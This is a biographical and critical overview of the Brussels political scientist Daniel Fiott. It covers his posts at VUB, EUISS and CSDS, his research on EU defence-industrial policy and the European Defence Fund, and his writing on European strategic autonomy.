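# Daniel Fiott: career and main publications on European defence

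## Education, posts, editing and teaching

Daniel Fiott is a political scientist in Brussels who studies European defence, especially how the European Union pays for, regulates and organises its defence industry. He is an assistant professor at the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS) of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). According to his CSDS staff profile, *Daniel Fiott*, he heads the centre's programme on defence, investment and innovation and is also a non-resident senior fellow of the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid. Before taking up his CSDS post, he spent almost six years as an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS).

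### Studies and first posts, 2005–2016

Fiott studied for a BSc in International Studies at the Open University from 2005 to 2007, then for an MPhil in International Relations at Cambridge in 2008–2009. VUB dates the MPhil award to 1 July 2009. In 2008 he wrote or co-wrote four articles for the International Security Information Service Europe, a think tank. Two dealt with Guinea-Bissau, one with a French defence white paper, and one with the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states may have to act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities.

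From 2009 to 2012 Fiott worked at the College of Europe, a postgraduate school of European studies in Bruges. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Fiott, 2025) lists the papers he wrote there. Few of them concern arms, and their subjects include climate change in Africa, rare earths, the Chinese navy and parliamentary democracy. In a 2011 paper he asked whether Frontex, the EU's border agency, could be a model for the Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP), under which the EU runs military and civilian missions abroad. He returned to that idea in a journal article two years later. His first peer-reviewed article, from 2010, was about Malta's foreign policy, and Malta has remained a side interest.

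The defence industry became his main subject after he joined VUB's Institute for European Studies as a researcher in 2012. In *EU Crisis Management*, slides for a talk in Brussels, Fiott (2013) explained that, unlike in most sectors, governments buy what defence firms make and are often key shareholders in them, sometimes through a "golden share" (a holding with special rights of control). In 2015 he published an article on possible rivalry between the European Commission and the European Defence Agency (EDA), an EU agency set up in 2004 through which member states plan and run joint defence projects.

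The Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO), which funds university research in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, awarded him a doctoral fellowship from October 2014 for a project titled "The State, the Company and Europe". Luis Simón, who now directs CSDS, was the academic responsible for the project at VUB. The grant record, researchportal.be's *The State, the Company and Europe*, gives an end date of September 2018, but Fiott's entry on the same database, *Daniel Fiott*, lists him as an FWO fellow only until 2016. The later date is probably the grant's planned end, since he left for the EUISS in September 2016. He received his PhD in 2017, and Routledge published his book on the same subject, *Defence Industrial Cooperation in the European Union* (Fiott, 2019), two years later.

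Fiott also worked as an editor during these years. Encompass' *Daniel Fiott*, a contributor's note from his time as an FWO researcher, names him as a senior editor of *European Geostrategy*, and Egmont Institute's *Daniel Fiott* includes his January 2015 commentary on that publication's future. He edited two collections for Egmont, a Brussels think tank associated with the Belgian foreign ministry. He and Sven Biscop edited the first, *The State of Defence in Europe: State of Emergency?* (November 2013). The second, in 2015, gathered national perspectives on the CSDP and included his own chapter on Malta. That year he and Joachim Koops also published an academic volume on the responsibility to protect, so he had not entirely dropped his earlier interest.

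In May 2016 he won the Palliser Prize of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London. CSDS's *Daniel Fiott awarded the Palliser Prize by IISS* (2016) reported that the winning essay, "Modernising NATO's Defence Infrastructure with EU Funds", had appeared in the institute's journal *Survival*. CSDS explained that the prize goes to the best essay submitted to *Survival* on a European subject by an author under 40. It is the only prize that recurs in accounts of his career.

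### The EU Institute for Security Studies, 2016–2022

The EUISS is the EU agency that analyses foreign, security and defence policy. It dates from January 2002 and has its headquarters in Paris and a liaison office in Brussels. Before he arrived, Fiott had been an associate analyst there, and in 2014 he had written four short papers for the institute and a chapter on defence research for its yearbook.

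An analyst at such an agency works under different conditions from a university researcher. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/75/CFSP* (2014) sets the rules. Member states fund the institute in proportion to their national income, and each has a seat on its Board, which the EU's foreign-policy chief (the High Representative) or a deputy chairs. The Board approves the work programme every November, and its members are told in advance whom the director intends to appoint as an analyst. The Political and Security Committee, made up of national representatives, provides political supervision. However, the decision guarantees the director and analysts "intellectual independence and operational autonomy".

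In practice, an analyst is free to reach his own conclusions, but he works within a programme that governments have approved and writes mostly for officials. A doctoral researcher with an FWO grant, by contrast, takes his own question to a funder and answers to supervisors, examiners and journal referees. Fiott's list of publications reflects his move from one role to the other. He lists ten peer-reviewed journal articles for 2016 to 2018 and none for 2019 to 2021. For those last three years he lists nearly forty policy papers, counting chapters in policy reports and volumes he edited, though he also published the Routledge book and four chapters in scholarly collections. MaltaToday, a newspaper in Malta, also distinguished his views from the institute's, printing his articles with a note, still on its *Daniel Fiott* page, that he wrote "in a personal capacity".

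Sources disagree about his job title at the institute. VUB lists him as Security and Defence Editor from September 2016 to June 2022, and most biographies written while he was there also call him that, including the International Centre for Defence and Security's 2019 speaker's page, *Daniel Fiott*. CSDS now calls him a former "Senior Analyst", as does the Elcano Royal Institute's *Daniel Fiott*. "Editor" is better supported as his formal title, but "Senior Analyst" is not a misleading description of his work, since the Council's rules recognise only two kinds of permanent staff at the institute, analysts and administrators.

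Fiott wrote or edited the 2017 to 2022 editions of the *Yearbook of European Security*, the EUISS's annual reference book, all but one of them with colleagues. On its page for Marco Zeiss, one of those colleagues, the institute describes the 2021 edition as an overview of the previous year's significant events and a record of developments in the EU's external action and defence policy. The 2019 edition, which Fiott produced alone, has 112 pages, and the next one, with Vassilis Theodosopoulos, has 304.

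In 2020 he edited *The CSDP in 2020*, a 160-page book on the policy's legacy and ambitions, and wrote its introduction and a chapter on the EU as a military actor. He also edited two of the institute's Chaillot Papers, a series of longer studies. The first, in 2021, was on European sovereignty. The second, in 2022, was on EU defence strategy, and he edited it with Gustav Lindstrom, then the institute's director. He also contributed to collections of imagined crises edited by his colleague Florence Gaub. His scenario for the 2016 collection was a second Russian intervention in Ukraine, and one of his two for 2019 was an American withdrawal from Europe.

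Fiott's job included speaking at events. He took part in conferences of the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, in 2017 and 2019, and in a symposium on hybrid warfare in November 2020, according to EUISS's list of events, *Activities*. He also appeared before the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and EUISS noted that the defence publisher Janes later cited his work on space. According to geopolitique.eu, he represented the institute on the Executive Academic Board of the European Security and Defence College, which provides training and education in the CSDP under a Council decision published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Fiott and Fotini Bellou edited a book for the college's summer university in 2020.

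His influence on EU policy from this position is harder to establish. In his staff profile, CSDS credits him with contributions to the EU Global Strategy and with "assisting in the drafting" of the Strategic Compass, the security and defence plan that the EU adopted in March 2022. Neither VUB's research portal nor the Elcano Royal Institute repeats these statements.

The EU published the Global Strategy in June 2016, three months before Fiott took up his post. He had written about the strategy in 2015, while still at VUB, and at the institute he co-edited a collection of expert views on what should follow it, with Antonio Missiroli and Jan Joel Andersson. His documented contribution is therefore to the debate before the strategy and to the follow-up. The timing fits a role in drafting the Compass much better. Between 2020 and 2022 he published several papers on it, covering the common threat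 analysis that preceded it, its four headings, and its possible effects on space and naval policy. He could plausibly have written these papers either as someone who helped with the drafting or as an outside analyst who followed the process closely.

CSDS says on his profile that he has published over 250 papers. His own list of October 2025 has about that many entries, but that total includes book reviews, translations and his introductions to volumes he edited. Roughly seven in ten entries are policy papers.

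### Teaching and commissioned studies

While at the EUISS, Fiott was also a visiting lecturer at the Brussels School of International Studies, the University of Kent's branch in the city, where he taught on a module called European Foreign and Security Policy. CSDS dates this post from 2018 and researchportal.be from 2017. The earlier date is right, because the University of Kent's *Daniel Fiott* (2017), a profile posted on 5 December that year, already describes him as a visiting lecturer. The post ended in 2022. He also remained at VUB as a visiting professor at the Institute for European Studies, according to the *List of Authors* in a handbook on the CSDP. So he did not fully leave VUB when he moved to the agency in 2016, and much of his later career involved people he had met there. He and Simón first published together in 2014, on Europe after the American "pivot" to Asia, and were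 still publishing together in 2025.

Fiott has regularly contributed to studies for the European Parliament. He wrote two chapters for a study it commissioned in 2015, one on trade policy and one on industrial policy as ways to support defence capabilities. He then worked on studies of common standards for armaments in 2018 and parliamentary scrutiny of the European Defence Fund (EDF) in 2019. The EDF has paid for joint defence research and development from the EU budget since 2021, so the 2019 study appeared before any of the money had been spent. Two more studies, in 2020 and 2022, were about space.

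In 2023 the Parliament published two studies that he wrote with VUB colleagues. He and Simón proposed an agenda for EU defence after the Versailles summit of 2022. He and Giulia Tercovich examined qualified majority voting in foreign policy, which would let a large majority of governments take decisions that now usually require unanimity. A later study, written with Steven Blockmans, discusses how to put the concept of "European Defence Projects of Common Interest" into practice.

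### The Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy

Fiott left the EUISS in June 2022 and returned to VUB, this time to CSDS, which the university long presented as part of its Brussels School of Governance. There he took charge of the Defence and Statecraft programme. It covered defence, geopolitics and technology, including cyberdefence, outer space and the maritime domain, a broader range than his own research.

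In its review of the year, CSDS (2023) listed a team of five for the programme, including two doctoral researchers and a coordinator, and more than 25 publications. Fiott's included two journal articles on the defence industry and the war in Ukraine, and several of CSDS's short policy briefs. The programme ran a year-long project on transatlantic defence with NATO's Public Diplomacy Division and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, with one public event in each capital. Its partners for other events included the US Mission to the EU, Taiwan and the US Military Academy.

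The programme also holds an annual forum. In March 2025, Fiott chaired a panel there on defence production, whose members were a European Commission official, the head of the European defence manufacturers' association and analysts from two think tanks (CSDS, 2025). His research is about people in these roles. The university post has given him more freedom to choose his subjects than the agency could, but he is not much more independent of the institutions he studies, some of which fund part of the work.

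Fiott is currently responsible for VUB's part in S.W.I.F.T (Sustainable Water Innovations for Fielded Troops), a project that develops ways of treating and reusing water in military field camps. The National Technical University of Athens coordinates the consortium of twelve organisations, and the project runs for 42 months, from June 2025 to November 2028. The European Defence Fund provides the entire budget of about €3.97 million, according to the European Union's *S.W.I.F.T* (2024) project sheet. Fiott has also published several assessments of the Fund. Nothing suggests that the water project has influenced them, and taking part presumably teaches a researcher things about EU funding that documents do not, but readers of the assessments should know about the connection.

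His other listed project, "The weaponisation of Ideas", runs from January 2026 to the end of 2029. It is about competition between the United States and China in "the symbolic field", a term from its title. Caterina Carta leads it, and Fiott is one of four co-supervisors.

He is also affiliated with the Elcano Royal Institute, where he writes on defence and the defence industry, often focusing on Spain. He has analysed how Spanish firms fared in the EDF's yearly competitions, and in 2025 he wrote a longer report with Félix Arteaga and Simón on whether Spain could benefit from Europe's rearmament.

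His programme at CSDS has recently changed its name. An older version of his CSDS profile, which lists no publication later than 2025, lists him as head of Defence and Statecraft. The newer version, which includes papers from 2026, lists him as Head, Defence, Investment and Innovation. The new name describes what he publishes more closely. His recent papers include an article on Europe's rearmament dilemmas in the journal *Current History*, a review of the EDF's first five years, a brief on what the troubled Franco-German-Spanish fighter project FCAS could mean for joint EU programmes, and a study of artificial intelligence in Belgian defence. The older profile lists him as a non-resident fellow at Elcano, and the newer one as a non-resident senior fellow.

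## Research on how the EU makes defence-industrial policy

Governments have usually kept their arms industries away from EU law. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state depart from EU rules where its essential security interests are at stake. EUISS explains that for decades governments read the article as exempting the whole defence sector from the internal market. The Court of Justice treats it as an exception for particular cases. In a policy brief, Fiott (2024) writes that France could hardly put a nuclear submarine out to open tender without exposing its nuclear weapons programme, but that a government could not cite national security to reserve orders for army T-shirts for domestic suppliers.

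In his doctoral research and the 2019 book on the same subject, Fiott asked why these same governments agreed between 2003 and 2009 to create the EDA and to adopt two directives on the arms market, known together as the defence package.

### Bargains between governments

The book starts from liberal intergovernmentalism, a theory that the American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik developed in the 1990s. According to the theory, EU integration results from bargains between governments whose aims come mainly from domestic economic interests. Firms and other groups press their government, which then decides what it wants from Europe. A government with large arms manufacturers will probably want foreign customers for them and protection for their orders at home, while one without them will want cheap equipment or a share of the work. Governments then bargain, and those that can most easily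 do without a deal have the most leverage. Once they agree on the substance, they decide how much power to give EU bodies, and they give more when they doubt that the others will keep to the deal.

Fiott accepts that economic preferences are essential but argues that they explain only part of what happened. He argues that governments also use the EU's institutions and laws to reaffirm that they have the last word on national economic interests in this sector. Although a common legal framework normally takes some control away from a government, it can make the remaining control more secure. If a directive lists the cases in which a state may avoid open competition, the state can cite EU law to defend a practice that a court might otherwise have condemned. Consistent with this reading, Fiott recalls in his policy brief that governments insisted on keeping Article 346 when they adopted the two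 directives.

The book has a chapter on each of three cases: the creation of the EDA, the transfers directive and the procurement directive.

### The agency and the Commission

The EDA fits the argument most easily. National defence ministers sit on its steering board, and governments can choose which projects to join. *Defence Agency vs. Commission* (Bauer 2005), written soon after the agency was created, described its two tasks as identifying what equipment was needed and acquiring it. *Who calls the shots*, a report from the Swedish research institute SIEPS, still lists tight control of the agency among the ways governments dominate EU defence. Through such a body, governments can share the cost of developing weapons while giving up very little power.

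The European Commission influenced the same industry through its powers over the internal market and industrial policy. Fiott (2015), in *The European Commission and the European Defence Agency*, analysed this as "mandate overlap", meaning that two bodies have responsibilities for the same subject. In his account, the EDA works ad hoc and by project, for example by helping a few governments plan an aircraft together, while the Commission tries to change the structure of the market with rules for all buyers and sellers. Fiott then examined whether either body had departed from its mandate between 1996 and 2013. He found evidence of rivalry, especially when governments chose one body or the other to secure their own interests.

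Fiott's *Strategic competition* (2023) argues that the Commission became important in the defence industry partly because several larger member states encouraged it. Governments therefore influence what might look like a turf war between officials, which helps to explain why the balance between the Commission and the EDA keeps shifting. In October 2025, EU leaders did not approve the Commission's roadmap for its Readiness 2030 defence plan and called for a stronger EDA. *Defence* (2025), an analysis from the French think tank IRIS, described this as a win for the governments.

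### The transfers directive

Before the defence package, a firm that wanted to send military goods to another member state usually needed a separate licence for a fixed quantity of one product to one recipient. Butler and Trybus (2017) point out in *The internal market and national security* that states treated these deliveries like exports to countries outside the EU. Directive 2009/43/EC introduced common types of licence. A general licence allows any supplier that meets the published conditions to send the listed goods to recipients such as another member state's armed forces or a company that its own government has certified as reliable. A global licence covers repeated deliveries by one supplier, and individual licences remain for other cases. Each government still decides which goods qualify for which licence.

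In *Patriotism, Preferences and Serendipity*, Fiott (2017) asked why governments agreed to this law when it ultimately made little difference to how the market worked. The question is especially difficult for liberal intergovernmentalism, because if firms stood to gain little, their interests do not explain years of negotiation well.

His answer adds two other approaches, judicial politics and economic patriotism. Judicial politics is the study of how courts, and the expectation of court rulings, affect what governments do. Because the Court read Article 346 narrowly, governments could no longer assume that their arms rules were beyond challenge. This gave them a reason to prefer legislation, which they could help to write. Economic patriotism, as Hoeffler (2023) explains it in *Arming Fortress Europe*, is policy that favours the firms of a particular territory. It can be liberal as well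 as protectionist, since a government may open a market because it expects its own firms to do well there. Liberal intergovernmentalism explains the bargain itself. Governments with very different industries could all accept the text because it left so many decisions to each of them.

This combination explains the puzzle well. If governments were under legal pressure, even a weak law served them, because it addressed the legal problem and required little of them. But it is hard to tell how much each part of the explanation contributes. If concern about the Court alone would have led governments to agree, patriotism and domestic interests explain only the details of the text.

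Later research mostly supports Fiott's premise about the market. Butler and Trybus call the directive a significant first step, but find that its ambivalent approach to minimum harmonisation (common minimum rules that states can add to) made it less effective. In *The EU Defence Market Directives* (2020), Marrone and Nones conclude that the directive did not simplify or reduce national controls enough.

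The directive's effect on national law was more noticeable. In *Convergence around what*, Bonaiuti (2020) compared arms-export rules in the United Kingdom, Italy and Hungary before and after the directive on eight dimensions, including transparency, the role of parliament and the weight of economic against political considerations. The changes were uneven, but overall they favoured a "pro-industry" model over ethical and political regulation. Firms would have cared about that even if trade between member states hardly changed, so domestic economic interests may explain more of the directive's appeal than its small effect on the market suggests.

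### The procurement directive and rival explanations

Directive 2009/81/EC requires governments to hold non-discriminatory tenders for military equipment. Meershoek (2021) explains that it was hoped to bring European manufacturers economies of scale and make Europe more self-sufficient. But the exemptions are wide. The directive does not cover new products that two or more member states develop in a joint research programme, or purchases from another government, and states can still invoke Article 346.

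Hoeffler's account of the negotiations is close to Fiott's argument. France suggested that only EU firms should benefit from the new competition. Most governments refused, partly because they thought protectionism would be economically disastrous and partly because they wanted the EU to remain within a transatlantic market centred on NATO. They also expected French industry to gain most from a closed market. The final text was ambiguous enough that the British government could regard it as market opening and the French government could regard it as a first step towards an EU industrial policy.

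Member states at first opposed a procurement directive but changed their position between 2004 and 2007. Strikwerda (2017) attributes this change to a sense of obligation to respect internal market rules. This is a serious challenge to explanations based on interests, because it is not obvious that the interests of arms firms changed much in three years. Such explanations could still hold if the legal pressure Fiott describes in his account of the transfers directive made it riskier for governments to refuse to legislate, even though they wanted the same things as before. It is difficult to tell the two explanations apart from what governments said at the time, because a minister who felt bound by market rules and one who feared a court case would both have said that the rules must be respected.

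Other accounts give the Commission the leading role. Marrone and Nones describe a delicate process that the Commission led and member states influenced. For more recent years, The Loop's *Blurred boundaries*, a blog post based on an article about the EDF, describes how the Commission's role grows as technology and infrastructure become matters of security. These accounts are compatible with the claim that governments kept control, since the Commission can propose a law and choose when to do so, while governments decide how much of it to keep. Fiott's argument explains the exemptions better than it explains the timing.

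Case studies suit this kind of question because a researcher can establish the order of events, who wanted which clause, and whether a government changed its position before or after a court ruling. But all three of Fiott's cases ended in agreement, within six years and among largely the same governments, so they cannot show why other proposals fail or how much weight each cause has in general. The claim about control could also fit any result, because a weak law can be read as governments keeping control and a strong one as governments getting what they wanted. The best evidence against the claim would be a rule that governments tried and failed to escape.

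### Whether the procurement rules worked

Santopinto (2026), in *Towards the Reform of Directive 2009/81/EC on Defence Procurement*, a note for IRIS, concludes that in most cases the responsible authorities did not apply the directive. EPRS's *EU Defence Package* (2020), a study by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the share of defence contracts published on the EU's electronic tender register rose only from around 8.5% in 2011–2015 to 11.71% in 2016–2018. In June 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, estimated that governments still made around 80% of defence purchases by direct award, without an open tender. Santopinto thinks the true figure may be slightly lower. Around 70% of contracts go to domestic suppliers, and most of the others go to companies outside the EU.

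Enforcement was weak too. The Commission opened a few infringement cases against governments but pursued none of them to the end, and companies seldom went to court.

All this fits Fiott's argument better than Strikwerda's. Most governments did not feel obliged to use the directive, even if they felt obliged to accept it. Still, the figures do not show that governments planned in 2009 to avoid it. Santopinto gives four reasons why they did. Countries with large defence industries wanted to protect their national champions, while those with smaller industries wanted local production and subcontracts for their own firms. Both motives fit an account based on national economic interests. Many governments also used the exemption for government-to-government sales to buy American equipment, a choice that partly reflects alliances. Finally, several administrations, including Germany's, avoided the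 directive because they lacked the capacity to apply such complicated rules, rather than to keep control.

The Commission plans to reform the directive. Santopinto argues that reform makes sense only if the new rules favour European products. But governments are still divided on such a preference, much as in 2009. When the Parliament recently tried to reserve some simpler procedures for European equipment, most governments in the Council opposed the move, despite French objections.

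### From market rules to subsidies

The EU turned to subsidies through the European Defence Fund (EDF). In *From Liberalisation to Industrial Policy*, Fiott (2024) calls this a "geoeconomic turn" and explains it as a response to problems of technology control, security of supply and geopolitical competition.

He again uses liberal intergovernmentalism, this time with relative gains theory, which holds that states care about how much they gain compared with others as well as whether they gain at all. The theory is useful here because it applies both to relations with powers outside the EU and to relations among member states. European governments may accept subsidies because they fear falling behind other powers, but a small member state may also worry that its contribution will mainly help French or German firms.

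Hoeffler agrees that the EU moved from market-making to subsidies, but considers the Fund less protectionist than it looks. A foreign-controlled company in the EU can receive money if it offers certain security guarantees. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) gives the Commission more of the credit for presenting industrial policy as a matter of security, which made it acceptable to governments that had long opposed intervention. The disagreement with Fiott is partly about whether outside threats changed what governments wanted, or the Commission persuaded them to see industrial policy as the answer to those threats.

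Fiott returned to these ideas in *In Every Crisis an Opportunity* (2023), where he asked whether Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had transformed EU defence. He used hypotheses from "new intergovernmentalism", the theory that since the early 1990s governments have deepened integration by consensus while avoiding large transfers of power to the Commission and the Court. The article appeared little more than a year after the invasion, and he called his assessment preliminary.

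His other article on the war is harder to reconcile with that theory. In *Strategic competition*, he writes that the Commission is "effectively in charge of defense-industrial policy". It manages the EDF directly and has had its own department for defence industry and space. Yet he also holds governments largely responsible for the industry's fragmentation, because national and NATO plans have usually taken priority over EU ones. The Strategic Compass recognised this problem but, in his view, did little to solve it. Both claims can be true, because the Commission controls the EU's programmes while governments control most of the demand, but this division of power is less tidy than either version of intergovernmentalism would suggest.

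In his 2024 policy brief, Fiott examines how the older market rules interact with the newer subsidies. His example is the European defence industry programme (EDIP), which the EU was still preparing at the time and adopted in December 2025. If the EU prevented governments from using Article 346 in projects under the programme, large states might take their most sensitive projects elsewhere. If it allowed this, the main partners could avoid open tenders and choose their own suppliers, disadvantaging small firms in countries that had helped to pay. Fiott does not offer a full solution, but he recommends that the Commission publish guidance on how the directives apply to joint projects. He also criticises the EU for assuming that the directives and the Fund support each other. The Commission's latest evaluation of the directives at that time covered 2011 to 2015, before the Fund existed.

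### Counting the European Defence Fund

Since then Fiott has taken a simpler approach to the Fund by counting its projects. The Commission publishes the results of a call for projects each year. In a brief from May, Fiott (2025) sorted the projects in the first four sets of results by field, size, participants and coordinators. Fiott (2026) added the fifth set. The later brief gives the following yearly totals.

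| Call | EU funding | Projects | Entities taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €1.2 billion | 61 | 692 |
| 2022 | €832 million | 41 | 550 |
| 2023 | €1.2 billion | 61 | 670 |
| 2024 | €910 million | 62 | 625 |
| 2025 | €1.07 billion | 57 | 634 |

This totals about €5.2 billion for 282 projects, or roughly €1 billion a year. In *Strategic competition* he had put the Fund at about €1.5 billion a year. The number of projects in a category does not always reflect how much money it receives. Up to 2024, projects for innovation and small firms were 30.2% of the total, but naval combat received the most money, €432.9 million, with only 3.1% of the projects. The average project in those years had about 15 participants. The largest, on medical response and protection against chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, had 92.

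In the 2026 brief, Fiott wrongly reports 3,171 "unique entities" over five years. He adds the yearly totals, so an organisation that took part every year is counted five times. The French company Thales alone appears in 105 projects. Clapp (2025), in *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives over 1,300 entities in over 160 projects. That number of projects matches the first three calls, for which adding the yearly totals would give 1,912 entities. The national totals have the same problem. France has 167 entities in the 2025 brief and 588 in the 2026 brief, which is possible only if the later figure includes repeated participation. The difference between the two is therefore not evidence of growth.

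The figures on coordinators are more reliable, because each project normally has one lead. France has led 72 projects, Spain 48, Greece 32, Italy 30 and Germany 21. Together, these five countries have led 72% of all projects and more than four-fifths of those in the 2025 call, so leadership remains concentrated and became more so in the latest call. Industrial size alone does not explain this, since Greece has led more projects than Germany. Fiott emphasises that smaller states are increasingly active, and several do take part more often than before. Estonia, for example, has led nine projects.

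Fiott also looks for effects of the war in Ukraine. He finds no underwater warfare projects before it and six afterwards. The number of ground combat projects rose from five to 15, but the five apparently came from two calls and the 15 from three, so the yearly rate doubled rather than tripled. Spending was steady in most fields. The brief's opening summary therefore somewhat overstates the data when it says that the war accelerated investment in combat and defence capabilities.

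The Fund has also made the contrast in Fiott's 2015 article less clear. The Commission, whose approach he then called structural and market-based, now selects and pays for individual projects, and his figures show that it can attract participants. In the 2025 brief he goes further, saying that nobody can still claim that EU institutions are unable to manage relevant defence projects. That conclusion is premature on this evidence. He is more careful a year later, noting that the public data do not show how successful the projects have been. According to Clapp, the official interim evaluation found that the Fund had reduced duplication and brought in more small firms, but also called for simpler procedures. Fiott wants a substantially larger Fund after 2027 and more tolerance of failed research. Governments will struggle to judge either request until the Commission publishes the first projects'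 results.

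## Writing on European strategic autonomy

Europeans have argued about how much to rely on the United States since the EU first had a defence policy. At Saint-Malo in 1998, France and Britain called for the EU to be able to take military action on its own, which opened the way to the CSDP. The Clinton administration warned them not to separate Europe from NATO, duplicate the alliance's work or discriminate against allies outside the EU. The argument resurfaced before the 2003 Iraq War and again after 2016, when the United States pressed European governments to do more for their own defence but had misgivings about some of the EU programmes they planned to use.

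By then the goal was usually called "strategic autonomy". Surveys for *Independence play*, a study by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), found uncertainty and confusion about the term. Fiott (2018) named three views of it in *Strategic autonomy*, a brief for the EUISS. Autonomy as responsibility meant that Europeans should carry more of the burden within NATO, autonomy as hedging meant insurance in case the Americans withdrew, and autonomy as emancipation meant full independence from the United States.

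### Responsibility, hedging and emancipation

Supporters of responsibility want Europeans to take on more of NATO's work and to be able to run their own operations through the EU when necessary. They want the freedom to act but do not mind depending on the United States for equipment. The 2011 Libya campaign showed what Europeans lacked. They flew 90% of the air strikes, but the Americans supplied 85% of the fuel and most of the intelligence and surveillance. Doing more is also a way to persuade Washington to stay in Europe.

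Hedging is insurance against a gradual American withdrawal. The EU stays on good terms with the United States while developing what it would need to act alone, including a competitive arms industry. Fiott notes that this does not automatically make Europe less dependent overall. He adds that hedging is usually a strategy of second-tier or declining powers, which is not how the EU likes to see itself.

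Supporters of emancipation see autonomy as indivisible, so Europe has it only if it can protect itself with a full range of forces that European governments produce and own. They also want to avoid swapping dependence on the United States for dependence on China. Fiott estimated that the EU would have to add at least €32 billion to the €200 billion it was then spending on defence just to replace what the United States was spending on European defence in 2018. Aircraft carriers, submarines, air defence and satellites would cost much more.

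Whether an order for American fighter aircraft makes sense depends on what autonomy means. If it means responsibility, the order is sensible, because the aircraft perform well, work with those of other allies and strengthen ties with Washington. If it means hedging, the order has drawbacks, because the money does not go to the industry Europe would need if the Americans left, and Washington may keep a say over how the aircraft are used. If it means emancipation from the United States, the order contradicts that aim.

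Fiott also calculated where the equipment in EU countries' armed forces had come from, using inventories from December 2017.

| Equipment | Produced nationally | From another EU country | Joint European production | From outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft | 19.7% | 4.6% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| Main battle tanks | 48.6% | 32.9% | not given | 18.5% |
| Frigates and destroyers | 69.6% | 20.5% | 7.4% | 2.5% |

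The last column overstates dependence on the United States because it includes Soviet equipment, and the fighter figures add up to only 96.2%. The table better supports Fiott's other point, that governments concerned with industrial autonomy have mostly wanted it for their own country, especially in shipbuilding, and much less for Europe.

Fiott concluded that the EU was somewhere between responsibility and hedging. His evidence for hedging was the European Defence Fund (EDF) and the 34 projects then under way in Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework in which groups of member states develop forces and equipment together. But better European equipment also helps NATO, so the same projects could count as evidence of responsibility. The categories differ mainly in motive, and a government that wants to keep the Americans in Europe can join the same project as one that expects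 them to leave. His conclusion is therefore a fair description of what the EU was doing but a weaker explanation of why.

In a 2019 paper for the Egmont Institute, one commentator called Fiott's distinction useful but was impatient with the wider debate about degrees of autonomy, comparing the experts to angels dancing on pinheads. Fiott would presumably reply that degrees are central. He regards autonomy as a spectrum because full self-sufficiency is extremely difficult and some dependencies are useful.

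### Autonomy and sovereignty

By 2021 a second term, "strategic sovereignty", was in use alongside "strategic autonomy". Think-tank writers had done the most to spread it, applying it to trade, technology and medical supplies as well as defence. That July the EUISS published Chaillot Paper 169, *European Sovereignty*, by Fiott, Alcaro and colleagues (2021). Fiott wrote its introduction, first chapter and conclusion.

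Fiott argues that autonomy and sovereignty are related but different. Autonomy can be measured. If the EU cannot carry out an operation because it has too few transport aircraft, it knows what is missing and can buy more. Sovereignty concerns political authority, meaning what citizens, states and EU institutions owe each other. When governments could not find enough medical equipment at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, they had a supply problem, but they were also failing in a basic duty to keep people safe. Fiott compared the terms again in "A Clash of Concepts?", his chapter in *Beyond Autonomy*, a collection by Martill, Dobber and colleagues.

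Second, he argues that sovereignty should be a means rather than an end. If it were an end, Europeans would have to agree on who should hold it, and many would reject a single European authority. They could instead try to rescue the power of national governments, but that might require more EU law and funding, which could weaken those governments. Fiott avoids this problem by judging EU policy against the aims already in the EU treaties, such as peace, democracy and human rights. This is of limited help because those aims conflict. His examples are the proposed investment agreement with China and the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia, and he accepts that no formula can settle how to balance economic and strategic interests in such cases.

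In practice, sovereignty means managing dependence on others. For example, the EU might keep control of a technology's intellectual property while working with foreign companies. Critics often call such policies protectionist. Fiott answers that the charge is usually a "smokescreen" for the interests of foreign competitors, and that both the United States and China restrict access to their own markets. In December 2020 the EU proposed a shared "transatlantic technology space", and within three months President Biden had signed two orders favouring domestic production and secure American supply chains.

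This is a good reply to American and Chinese critics, but it does not show that the EU's measures are worthwhile. Most member states had rejected a closed defence market before 2009, and many had no foreign competitor to protect. Fiott's explanation of why Europeans depend on American technology is more useful. He thinks they often chose this dependence to secure American military support. A country with few arms firms of its own may therefore see European technological sovereignty as a risk to its security.

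### Europe between the United States and China

Fiott ended the 2018 brief by warning Europeans not to define autonomy only in relation to Washington, since they also had harmful dependencies on Russia and China. In 2025 he published two articles on the subject in the same issue of the *Journal of European Integration*. "Player and Playground: Europe in US-China Competition", written with Luis Simón, presents Europe in its title both as a power in its own right and as a place where the United States and China compete. The second role already appears in the Chaillot Paper, where Fiott observes that both powers want more access to the European market.

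The other article is "The Three Images of EU Strategic Autonomy: Perspectives on Wedging, Binding and Hedging". Hedging comes from the 2018 brief. Wedging and binding are established terms in the study of alliances, not new names for responsibility and emancipation. In wedging, a state tries to split a rival coalition or stop it from forming, for instance by offering one member better terms than the others. This fits China, which gains if the EU stays out of American trade and technology restrictions. In binding, a state ties another into an alliance or common rules to make it harder for that partner to leave or act alone. The United States can do this to bring European policy on China into line with its own. Europeans can do it too, and have long used NATO to keep the Americans committed.

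The 2018 categories describe what Europeans want for themselves. Wedging and binding, as usually defined, are things that states do to one another, so they bring the aims of the United States and China into the question of how autonomous the EU can be. They also complicate the case for emancipation, because an EU that broke away from the United States for its own reasons would still give China the split that wedging is meant to produce. Responsibility, by contrast, is compatible with binding, because Europeans who do more within NATO hope to hold the alliance together.

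### More money and more dependence

In March 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to increase defence spending by €800 billion. Fiott (2025) warned in a brief that month that this figure hid the problems of Europe's defence market. In an April brief, Fiott (2025) called the Commission's package credible but thought some of its schemes could reinforce the structural weaknesses the package was meant to correct. He did not think Europeans were ready for more defence integration, despite the war in Ukraine and Donald Trump's return to office.

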